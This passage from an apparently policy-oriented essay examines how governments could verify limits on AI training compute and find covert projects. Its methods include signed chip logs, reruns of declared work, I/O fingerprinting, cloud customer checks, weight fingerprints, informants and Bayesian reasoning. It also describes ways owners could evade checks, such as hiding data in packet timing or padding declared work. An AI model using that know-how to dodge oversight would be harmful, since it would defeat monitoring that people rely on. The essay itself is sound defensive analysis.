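| Rerunning a sample | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The code, data and model, which enter only a secured cluster | Building and guarding that cluster |
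| Power and traffic patterns | Whether chips seem to be training, answering users or idle | Everything except the rough pattern of use | One sensor per rack, or up to one per chip |
| Recording all traffic | Digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving, and the results of later checks | The data themselves | Installing the recorders and storing the data |

### Activity logs

Data-centre operators already collect much of the information an inspector would want. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, describes software that Nvidia announced in October 2026. The software combines readings from the GPUs, network, storage and job scheduler, and links each piece of equipment to the jobs running on it, so that operators can find the faulty part behind a slow job. The same records could show an inspector which job occupied each chip and for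 how long. But the owner runs the software and could edit its records, so they are useful only as a declaration that inspectors would need to check.

A log is stronger evidence if the chip produces and signs it. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme that relies on secure boot, a feature that makes a chip start only with approved system software. That software would record each job and sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. A counter that can only go up would show if the owner had deleted a certificate. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would allow both sides to agree on a program that examines the code and data inside the chip and releases only its result.

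Chipmakers already sell versions of these features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The features are probably not secure enough to stop a government. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

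Chinese inspectors would also have to rely on logs from Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors on logs from Huawei's. Signed logs could eventually show how chips are used in more detail than any other method, but an agreement that had to take effect soon could not depend on them.

### Rerunning a sample of declared work

Computing is unusual among activities that governments might want to inspect, because an inspector can repeat it. Hengrui Jia and colleagues published a way to check training by repeating parts of it in 2021, and Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 to use such checks to enforce rules on AI training. Baker and colleagues build on both. For a training run, the procedure would be roughly this:

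1. The owner saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short number computed from data. It changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can work back from it to the data.
2. After training, inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random.
3. The owner supplies the earlier snapshot of each pair, with the code and data for the next stretch of training.
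4. A trusted cluster repeats that stretch and compares the result with the later snapshot.

The sampling formula for chips also applies here. If the owner has falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, 59 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. For a model that answers users, inspectors would rerun a random sample of requests. They could check many physics simulations the same way as training runs, by repeating the calculation between two saved states.

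The owner would not have to hand over the model. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers in the trusted cluster, while the owner would control the building around them and check everything that left it. Only a short result, such as a pass or a fail, would come out. The cluster could be much smaller than the site it checks, but somebody would still have to build it. Emulating an unfamiliar chip in software can take about 10,000 times as much computing as using the chip itself, so the cluster would probably need some chips of the owner's type. The inspectors might not trust those chips, so they would have to compare the chips' results with those from other hardware.

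A matching result doesn't fully prove that the training happened as declared, because the owner might have constructed the record afterwards. Baker and colleagues point to defences that Dami Choi and colleagues tested in 2023. The owner must start from random values and use the training data in a random order, both of which inspectors can verify. Each snapshot should also show signs of memorising the most recent training data. These tests were limited, and a fixed random order is impossible in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own training data as it learns. This leaves a large gap, because developers now do much of their training this way.

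Owners could also hide other uses of their chips by overstating the declared work. They might declare nearly the same job twice or include steps that the chips never ran. Inspectors can search for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues expect the added steps to be harder to detect.

Reruns alone can't find an undeclared job, because inspectors draw the sample from the owner's declarations. Inspectors need reruns to confirm that the declared work is real and compute accounting to calculate how much chip capacity is left for other work.

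### Power draw and network traffic

Training a model and serving it to users put different loads on a data centre. In ordinary training, the chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together and a lot of data passes between racks. When a model answers users, the load follows demand and much less data passes between racks. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the fast links between racks can carry about 400 GB per second, while a rack of roughly 100 H100e needs only about 20 KB per second of incoming text to serve users. Even a crude sensor could detect a difference that large.

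This method reveals the least about the owner's business and could work with chips that are already installed. One sensor per rack would be fairly cheap but give only a rough answer. Baker and colleagues think a more precise answer might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

They regard classifying work by such measurements as a supplement, because it can distinguish training from use but can't tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. This is right for a site where the owner is allowed to train some models. At a site declared only for answering users, any training would be a violation, so detecting it would be enough to justify an inspection. Training is becoming harder to distinguish from use, though, because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model generating text, which looks like ordinary use.

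Governments could also limit traffic physically instead of watching it. The essay's author thinks that, with a year's preparation, governments could securely disconnect the fast links between racks and hold each rack to 100 KB per second, about five times the author's estimate of what text services need. This would badly slow ordinary training but have less effect on low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. It would also make the site useless for permitted training or for handling video.

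### Recording all data that enters and leaves

A secret training run is worth little to an owner who can't get the model out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore proposes putting a recorder on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world.

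The recorder computes a hash of all data that passes through it. The inspector receives only the hashes and notes the time of each, while the owner stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and asks for the matching data. The owner loads this data into a secured facility, which checks that the data matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it. To hide that it had sent out a secret model, the owner would have to produce other data that matched the hash but looked like an ordinary answer to a customer, which is practically impossible.

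Much of the design deals with mistrust between the two sides, and neither has to trust a chip that the other made. An owner could hide messages in the timing of data packets or in the technical fields that accompany them, so the device evens out the timing and overwrites those fields with random numbers. Both sides help generate the random numbers, and each has to commit to its contribution before seeing the other's. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of every bit that goes to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave.

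Cankaya and colleagues have specified the design of a device that they intend to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more. They estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to develop a demonstration version, using fairly cheap parts.

Storage should be affordable at a site that handles mainly text. At 20 KB per second per rack, a site with 10,000 H100e would receive about 63 terabytes of text a year. The formatting that services add to each word or fragment they send could multiply the volume by around 50, to about 3 petabytes, which would fit on roughly a hundred large hard disks. Recording the traffic inside the cluster is much harder. Baker and colleagues calculate that a recorder on a link between servers could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples.

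The main weakness is that a recorder at the boundary doesn't stop secret work inside it. A government could train a forbidden model and keep it in the data centre until the government withdrew from the agreement. The method also assumes that guards stop anyone from carrying out a disk or connecting a hidden cable. Cankaya and colleagues also leave open how to deal with information that an owner hides in users' requests, since those requests can contain almost anything. The recorders would therefore work best with a power or memory check that limits how much the chips could have done in secret.

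An early agreement should probably combine boundary recorders with reruns, since neither depends on new AI chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes such a combination. The target cost is below 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent, which would be $3 million for 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Nobody has shown that a complete system can meet these targets.

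### When results don't match

Rerunning a computation can give a slightly different answer even when the original was reported honestly. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change the next word a model writes. Inspectors therefore have to accept some mismatches, and researchers disagree about how serious a problem this is.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that with current prototypes, about 1 per cent of reruns produce a mismatch even at an honest site, or 10,000 in a million. About 90,000 reruns are enough to distinguish a mismatch rate of 1.1 per cent from the usual 1 per cent, but even a large sample would not reveal cheating that stayed within the usual rate. The essay calls for reducing the share of traffic that could escape checking to below 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of what the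 prototypes allow, before inspectors rely on reruns alone.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They think developers can remove most of the randomness from a model's answers at low cost, and they cite experiments in which random variation in training was small compared with the signs of cheating. The essay first concluded that nobody had shown that quick, cheap verification was feasible. Its author later added that reruns and memory checks are probably workable and that somebody would probably build prototypes of some measures within months. The remaining disagreement is mostly about engineering, so trials on a working data centre would do more to settle it than further argument.

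The essay suggests another possible standard, accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computing at declared sites, because a country might be hiding about 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere anyway, so narrowing the gap at declared sites further would add little. This standard makes sense for slowing the leading developers, but it is far too loose for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Even rare false alarms could damage an agreement. A hash might fail to match because of a software bug, a cosmic ray or an attempt to cheat, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, such a system would screen millions of computing jobs a day. At a million jobs a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about one false alarm a day. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated each alarm as a violation,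 but owners would have less reason to fear detection if they could always blame a malfunction.

The draft proposes extensive tests beforehand, so that both sides know what ordinary faults look like. It also proposes an agreed series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of error or intent. Baker and colleagues suggest requesting clarification first, then conducting focused investigations, and eventually pausing the suspect cluster temporarily. Each side should accept these steps before the agreement starts, because a government under suspicion will have strong reasons to object to them later.

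The draft also asks for evidence detailed enough to identify every pass of data through a model. An agreement that banned particular uses of AI might need that much detail, but one that only limited the size of training runs could start with much less, leaving fewer mismatches to explain and fewer secrets at risk.

### Customer checks for rented chips

A cloud company can declare its chips honestly without knowing what they are used for, because its customers decide that. Confidential Computing makes inspection harder, since its usual commercial purpose is to hide a customer's work from the cloud company. The customer would therefore have to declare the work, and the cloud company would have to confirm the customer's identity and how many chip-hours it used.

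A deal in Indonesia shows why the customer's identity matters. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Blackwell chips for about $100 million after signing up INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, as a client. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the racks could do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

The article says the servers went to China. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that export-control lawyers considered the arrangement legal, because sending Blackwell chips to China was illegal. Indosat's chief executive described INF as a foreign customer that had to meet the same requirements as any other. A rental fits these facts better, with the chips staying in Indonesia and INF using them over the internet.

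In that case, a search for smuggled chips would have found nothing wrong. A former Commerce Department official told the newspaper that a late Biden administration rule would have let the government examine the customer as well as the exporter. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, leaving the checks to the companies. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access partly fills this gap. INF's share of the capacity was more than seven times the rule's threshold, so a similar deal would now need a licence.

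A proper customer check would start with the customer's registration, owners and ultimate parent company, and compare the size of the order with the customer's business and source of funds. The cloud company would then record the chip-hours each customer used and report large totals. Inspectors would not need to see the customer's data or code. These checks use ordinary business records, so cloud companies could begin almost immediately.

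Reports from cloud companies would be much less effective against a customer who spread a job over several of them. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A project that divided this among ten companies would rent eight chips from each for a year, and no single order would look unusual. To detect the project, somebody would have to combine the reports from all the companies and group customers by their real owners. The shell companies that deceived server makers could also deceive cloud companies.

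Cloud companies also need a reason to look closely at customers who pay well. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring these companies to report violations, so that a failure to report would count as evidence of their involvement. This would work only if the rules stated which checks a company had to make, since otherwise it could claim it didn't know about the violation.

### Evidence without the owner's consent

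Until an agreement gives inspectors access, outsiders depend on what owners reveal by accident. One source is DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program for monitoring GPUs. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* explains that the program reports the hardware, memory use, workload, power consumption and errors. The Israeli security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read this information without a password. They belonged to about 300 organisations, nearly half of them in the United States.

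In October 2026, Liu reported in The Information (*Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*) that Lava had found 32 B300s, which are restricted Blackwell chips, in systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. If a B300 is about as fast as a B200 in 8-bit arithmetic, 32 of them equal about 80 H100e, just enough for a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP.

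Lava's own account was more cautious. It did not name China Telecom, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava said the servers' internet addresses appeared to be in China, but that the owner could have routed traffic through China from chips elsewhere. It also said the finding did not establish a breach of export controls. The 32 chips were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at apparently Chinese addresses, including 374 Blackwells and 1,156 RTX 4090 gaming cards.

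Nvidia did not deny the finding. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson said that recent court cases showed diversion of "less than one half of one percent" and called it "a drop in the bucket". That figure covers only cases that reached court. Epoch AI estimates that all smuggling, detected or not, amounts to about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia says that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, and even half a per cent of 20 million is 100,000.

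The exposed data could be more useful than the headline finding. They include a unique identifier for each GPU, which Nvidia might be able to match with its sales records to find the original buyer. They also show how heavily each chip is working. Nearly 60 per cent of the roughly 12,000 GPUs in Lava's worldwide sample were idle when sampled. An analyst who took hourly readings for a year could estimate how many chip-hours a site had used, but not for what purpose.

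Few other sites will be this easy to observe. Lava has advised operators to restrict access to the tool, and a secret project would presumably not connect its monitoring to the internet.

Published AI models also contain evidence of the chips their developers used. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Will DePue, November 2026) recovered such traces and searched for the chip type and settings that would reproduce them. It matched six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell chips. For two of the models, running the calculation on real Blackwells confirmed the match.

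The method can distinguish versions of the same chip. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* explains that the B200 and B300 have 148 processor cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The researchers also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the method was right each time. With a sample of that size, its true accuracy could still be as low as 88 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

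The fingerprint identifies the type of chip that created a model's starting values, and the same type probably trained the model. It doesn't show where the chips were, so it can't distinguish smuggled Blackwells from rented ones in another country. The researchers separately estimated the scale of the training from each model's size and the data it needed. They concluded that training Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each took thousands of Blackwells running for two to three months.

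Under an agreement, inspectors could use the same test on declared models. If a developer said it had trained a model on H100s but the test matched the weights to Blackwells, inspectors would have a reason to ask where the Blackwells were. The test is cheap and needs no access to the data centre, but it requires the weights, which a covert project would keep secret.

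## Judging from all the evidence whether a hidden project exists

A search for a hidden AI project will usually end without proof. Analysts might have a gap in the chip accounts, a warehouse that gives off too much heat, and a rumour about engineers who have stopped publishing. Or they might have looked hard and found nothing. Either way, a government has to estimate how likely a project is to exist. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, shows how much each result should change the government's estimate.

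### When every method finds nothing

Suppose analysts start with a 30 per cent probability that a country has a hidden project. They search with satellite images, suppliers' records and informants, and each method would miss a real project 40 per cent of the time. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. When all three find nothing, the probability of a project falls to

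(0.3 × 0.064) ÷ (0.3 × 0.064 + 0.7) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent. The 0.7 is the starting probability that there is no project to find.

The weakest assumption here is that the three methods fail independently. A competent security service would try to defeat them all together, for example by buying chips through a front company, installing them in a chemical plant and employing only people it can watch. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a common cause makes all three methods fail, the chance of missing a real project rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064, or about 25 per cent, and finding nothing lowers the probability that a project exists only to about 10 per cent. Adding methods that fail for the same reason would hardly help, since even a hundred of them would lower that probability only to 8 per cent. Analysts would gain more from one method that fails for a different reason.

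The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability before the search | After three independent methods find nothing | With a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 10% |
| 60% | 9% | 27% |

All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often any of the methods misses a hidden data centre. The miss rate also depends on the size of the project. It might be 40 per cent for a site with 100,000 H100e, but it would be higher for a site with 100 H100e, which looks like an ordinary commercial building. If each method missed the smaller site 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden project from 30 per cent to 27. A government that says a rival has no hidden project should therefore say how large a project it means.

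### What false alarms cost

The calculation assumes that no method ever reports a project that doesn't exist. If each method instead raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, finding nothing would still mean that the probability of a hidden project was about 3 per cent. But a country with nothing to hide would set off an alarm about once every seven years.

How seriously analysts should take an alarm depends on how likely they thought a hidden project was beforehand. If they put the probability at 30 per cent, an alarm from at least one of the three methods raises it to 74 per cent. If they put it at 3 per cent, the same alarm raises it only to 17 per cent, so five out of six alarms would be false.

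If analysts waited until two methods agreed, they would cut false alarms to less than 1 per cent of years but miss a real project 35 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. Nuclear inspectors have a better solution. They use cheap methods that produce many false alarms to pick out suspicious places, then check those places with slower, more reliable methods. Baker compares this to pooled testing for a disease.

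The cost of a false alarm depends on the response. A government should act when the probability of a project exceeds

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of ignoring a real project)

If ignoring a real project would be 99 times as bad as a pointless visit, inspectors should visit once the probability that a project exists reaches 1 per cent. Public accusations need much stronger evidence, partly because governments will stop taking them seriously if they hear too many false ones.

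A false alarm would do the most harm under *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan came out on 9 July 2026 and would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains how the plan would deter cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if it detected a breach. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival government.

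If destroying innocent data centres is four times as bad as leaving a real project alone for another month, a government should wait until it is 80 per cent sure. In the example, even with a starting probability of 30 per cent, an alarm would not raise the probability that far. But the extra checks needed to avoid a mistake take time, and Forethought's first concern about the plan is whether governments could detect violations quickly as well as reliably.

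### Informants, interviews and money

Physical evidence can show that a building has too much cooling for a warehouse, but it often takes a person to explain why. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists eight ways to find or prevent covert projects, with whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second. Neither needs new technology. They matter most for a project that only develops new algorithms, because such work can need very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations in two leading models took fewer than eight H100e to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

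An informant needs a safe way to report and a reason to do it. Scher takes as his model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families. Exposing a government's secret data centre would not produce a fine to share, so the parties to an agreement would have to pay rewards from their own budgets.

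Baker and colleagues warn that the inspected side might punish informants, or block or alter their messages. They suggest that inspectors meet every employee for the same length of time, so that nobody stands out. The two sides could also agree in advance that informants may describe the violation and give leads for an investigation, but may not hand over copies of models, data or code. These precautions would work well at a declared site, but inspectors would not be holding such meetings with people at a secret one. Those people would need some way to contact inspectors from outside work, and probably a way out of the country.

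Inspectors could also question researchers and officials who might know about a project. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the plants they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. That would protect an innocent researcher, but a neutral observer would be better because government oversight would put a representative of the suspected government in the room.

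Fairly few people are worth watching. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for the number of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI. An intelligence agency could notice if several specialists in training large models left their jobs, stopped publishing and moved to the same city. It might also find chip rentals or unexplained salaries in financial records, and its officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project or customers for undeclared chips. A state can hide much of this, as China did by giving recruits to its EUV programme false names.

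Human sources may become less useful as AI takes over research. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A hidden project might then need chips and a few technicians but hardly any researchers, so there would be fewer people to recruit as informants and fewer disappearances to notice.

### Turning a tip into evidence

A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so somebody has to check it. Suppose a search that found nothing has left the probability of a hidden project at 3 per cent, and an informant then names a building. If such a report is ten times as likely when a project exists as when it doesn't, the probability rises to about 24 per cent. A second report should count for much less if both informants heard the story from the same person.

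Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to places the host government has not declared, are meant for this situation. Scher and colleagues call them critical to MIRI's draft treaty, whose central technical body would depend mainly on member governments for intelligence about where to look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a challenge inspection at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, nobody has ever used this power, so no one knows from experience how a government with something to hide would respond.

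The rules for approving an inspection affect how useful it is. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would require approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, giving a suspect time to find allies. As MIRI describes its proposed treaty, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Scher also proposes search warrants for computers and files, perhaps approved by an international judge the host country has accepted. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so documents might remain after the chips are gone.

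Chips are easier to remove than nuclear contamination. Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find uranium particles long after the equipment has left, but a GPU leaves no comparable trace. The racks, heavy cables and cooling would be harder to remove, but they would not show how many chips the building had held or what those chips had computed. Inspectors should therefore monitor the site by satellite from the moment they give notice and, once they arrive, stop lorries from leaving.

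A refusal is also evidence, though usually weak. If a guilty government would be twice as likely to refuse as an innocent one with military secrets to protect, a refusal would raise the probability of a hidden project from 20 per cent to about a third. If the IAEA cannot verify that a state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council without proving that it diverted nuclear material. Baker says the agency in practice mostly waits for clearer evidence of a serious violation.

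### What secret nuclear programmes show

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired them as a member, though North Korea did after announcing its withdrawal. Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for this encouraging record. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA's older inspection system failed to detect. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and related foreign purchases by South Korea. Several years after Israel bombed a building in Syria, the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

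In the late 1990s, states began to adopt stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice. But inspectors still need to know where to go. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comparable way to search a whole country. The IAEA in turn makes the tips more credible. Other governments have reason to doubt a rival's secret evidence, but they may believe samples that international inspectors collected.

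Iran is the best example of the two working together. After tips from other states, the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites while Iran was applying an Additional Protocol. All three contained uranium particles from human activity that Iran struggled to explain. The agency established that undeclared work had taken place, but Iran's limited cooperation kept it from learning the details. It is also unclear how long the work had gone on before inspectors found out.

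The stronger system's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because few states have tested it. Baker finds only one state, Iran, that pursued weapons while applying an Additional Protocol. Doubts can last for years even when no state is deliberately challenging the system. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with such protocols had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive material at declared sites, but it has no equivalent figure for secret sites.

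Intelligence can also wrongly conclude that a whole programme exists. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Much of the case about mobile biological laboratories came from a single defector, who later admitted lying. Several governments shared this blind spot and repeated his claims, which made the claims look better supported than they were.

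The nuclear record may also omit secret programmes that were never discovered. Baker considers this unlikely for weapons, because states that build them usually want others to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal old programmes. But a government with a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly. AI projects would also be harder to find because, as Scher points out, chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint. The detection rate for nuclear programmes therefore probably overstates the chance of detecting a covert AI project.

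### How many people have to keep the secret

Researchers seem to disagree about whether an AI project could stay hidden, partly because they have different kinds of projects in mind.

| Source | Hidden project considered | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | Tens of thousands of small sites training one model | Very unlikely to stay secret |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | One concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e | Impossible to rule out with full confidence |
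| AI Futures Project | About 500,000 H100e against a world total of 200 million in 2029 | Possible, but too slow to be dangerous for years |

MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians needed for so many sites would keep quiet. Inspectors who found one site might also be able to trace its connections to the others. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but say that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The two judgements are compatible, because a government might think there is only a 3 per cent chance that a site exists and still be unable to rule it out.

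MIRI's argument depends on the number of people involved. If each has the same small chance of talking in a year, and they decide independently, then

chance that nobody talks = (1 − yearly chance of talking)^(people × years)

If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing the project, a project with 10,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret for two years. With 1,000 people the chance is about 14 per cent, and with 100 it is 82 per cent. The argument that leaks would reveal a hidden project is therefore convincing for a network of tens of thousands of sites. It is weak at MIRI's own limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 80 H100e could reach in a year. Those chips would fit in five sites of 16 H100e each, and a dozen trusted people could probably look after them.

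Reports from insiders may not be independent either, because people under the same threat may all stay silent. Technicians who don't know what the machines are for have nothing to report. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a nuclear bomb. The public learned of it only after Hiroshima, though Soviet spies had known for years. An AI agreement that made every technician aware of the rules would make reports more likely, because technicians would then realize that an unmarked room full of GPUs might be illegal.

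MIRI and the AI Futures Project also make different assumptions about how many chips the first count would miss. MIRI expects the parties to locate a very large share of existing chips, leaving little for a hidden network. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. A reader's comment on the group's *Plan A* follow-up post quotes this estimate.

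With a world total of 200 million H100e, that range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million before allowing for later detection, so the scenario's 500,000 is well below the group's central estimate. The 1.5 per cent of chips that Astral Codex Ten describes as untraced is close to the top of the range. The range assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Nobody could confirm with today's public data that an effort had stayed within the range, because the errors in that data alone can reach a million H100e.

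### Whether a small share of the world's chips is enough

A hidden project with 500,000 H100e could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, six times the highest training limit in the proposed agreements. Plan A can tolerate such a project because it judges danger by how much computing power the project has relative to everyone else. It expects about half of the 200 million H100e to be doing AI research and development, so the hidden project would have 1/200 of the computing power of its legal rivals combined.

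The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development) would go six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a hidden project with one two-hundredth of the computing power would progress about 60 times more slowly, so an explosion that took one year with all the computing power would take the project about 60 years. With 3 million H100e it would take about 15 years, which is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden chips would need more than a decade.

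This is a long extrapolation from an uncertain rule. Across the interval, the delay for 500,000 H100e ranges from 18 to 120 years. The AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

The argument also assumes that the hidden project cannot take a shortcut. The most obvious is theft, because a project that stole a trained model would not need the computing power used to train it. The project could also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project lists both as areas that need more research. Its scenario assumes that governments soon become confident in their defences against theft.

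New algorithms could also give a hidden project a shortcut. Plan A would make AI research public, so a hidden project could read about others' advances. To limit this benefit, the plan would slow the search for better algorithms and rely more on adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy. In a discussion of the plan, one critic replied that researchers would probably still discover a powerful method that could run on modest hardware. Another participant thought this unlikely because most improvements depend on large amounts of computing. Some evidence supports that view, but it concerns past improvements and can't rule out a new kind of method.

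MIRI's draft treaty makes the opposite assumption and sets an absolute limit, because a model trained with enough computing might be dangerous however far ahead the legal developers are. If so, the ratio of 200 to 1 offers little protection, whereas if Plan A is right, inspectors can safely miss several hundred thousand chips for a while. Which assumption is right depends on how AI capabilities grow with computing and how well the stronger side could defend itself, so better searches can't settle the question.

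A slow project would also give investigators more time. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, a project has a 65 per cent chance of being found within ten years. If there is a 20 per cent chance that its concealment defeats every search, the chance of finding it falls to 52 per cent. The AI Futures Project hopes that reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing secrets will eventually improve the odds. Scher notes that scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable, though even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Governments shouldn't count on lie detectors when deciding how many untracked chips to tolerate now.

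### More assurance exposes more secrets

Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and political obstacles out of their analysis. In the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that these obstacles limit how much evidence inspectors can collect. A site with thousands of AI chips may serve commercial customers, military programmes and intelligence agencies at once. Inspectors who check it for forbidden training may also learn how quickly the country could expand its computing and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI analysis makes this problem worse because it can reveal more from the same records, including those inspectors collected years earlier.

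Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain about compliance. The other side's politicians use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. A technically better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

His historical example is the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty and exposure each government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, for which the inspections would have been necessary.

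Governments have since shown that they can break this cycle. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms treaties of the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but it accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker adds that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He expects that AI could follow a similar path if engineers first develop inspection methods that protect secrets and governments begin with a limited system. Daley is more doubtful that any method could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the opponent is a state.

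Daley's argument applies most strongly to challenge inspections, because a heavily guarded building with an unexplained power supply may well contain a legitimate military secret. If inspectors find a codebreaking centre there, the host has lost a secret and they have found no violation. Governments that expect this will refuse inspections more often, which makes each refusal weaker evidence of a hidden project. The argument applies less to satellites and informants, which don't need the suspect's permission.

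To reduce the problem, Daley proposes letting the inspected government check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants joint tests of evasion methods, with independent experts publishing how uncertain the results are. This would make it harder for opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

The parties would still have to decide how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. They might require a 90 per cent chance of finding any site with 10,000 H100e within six months of its starting work. The standard should include speed because, as Daley points out, a government cannot prevent a forbidden model if it learns of it only after the owner has trained and copied it. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100e would do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in those six months, so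 even a system that met this standard would be far too slow to enforce MIRI's limit.
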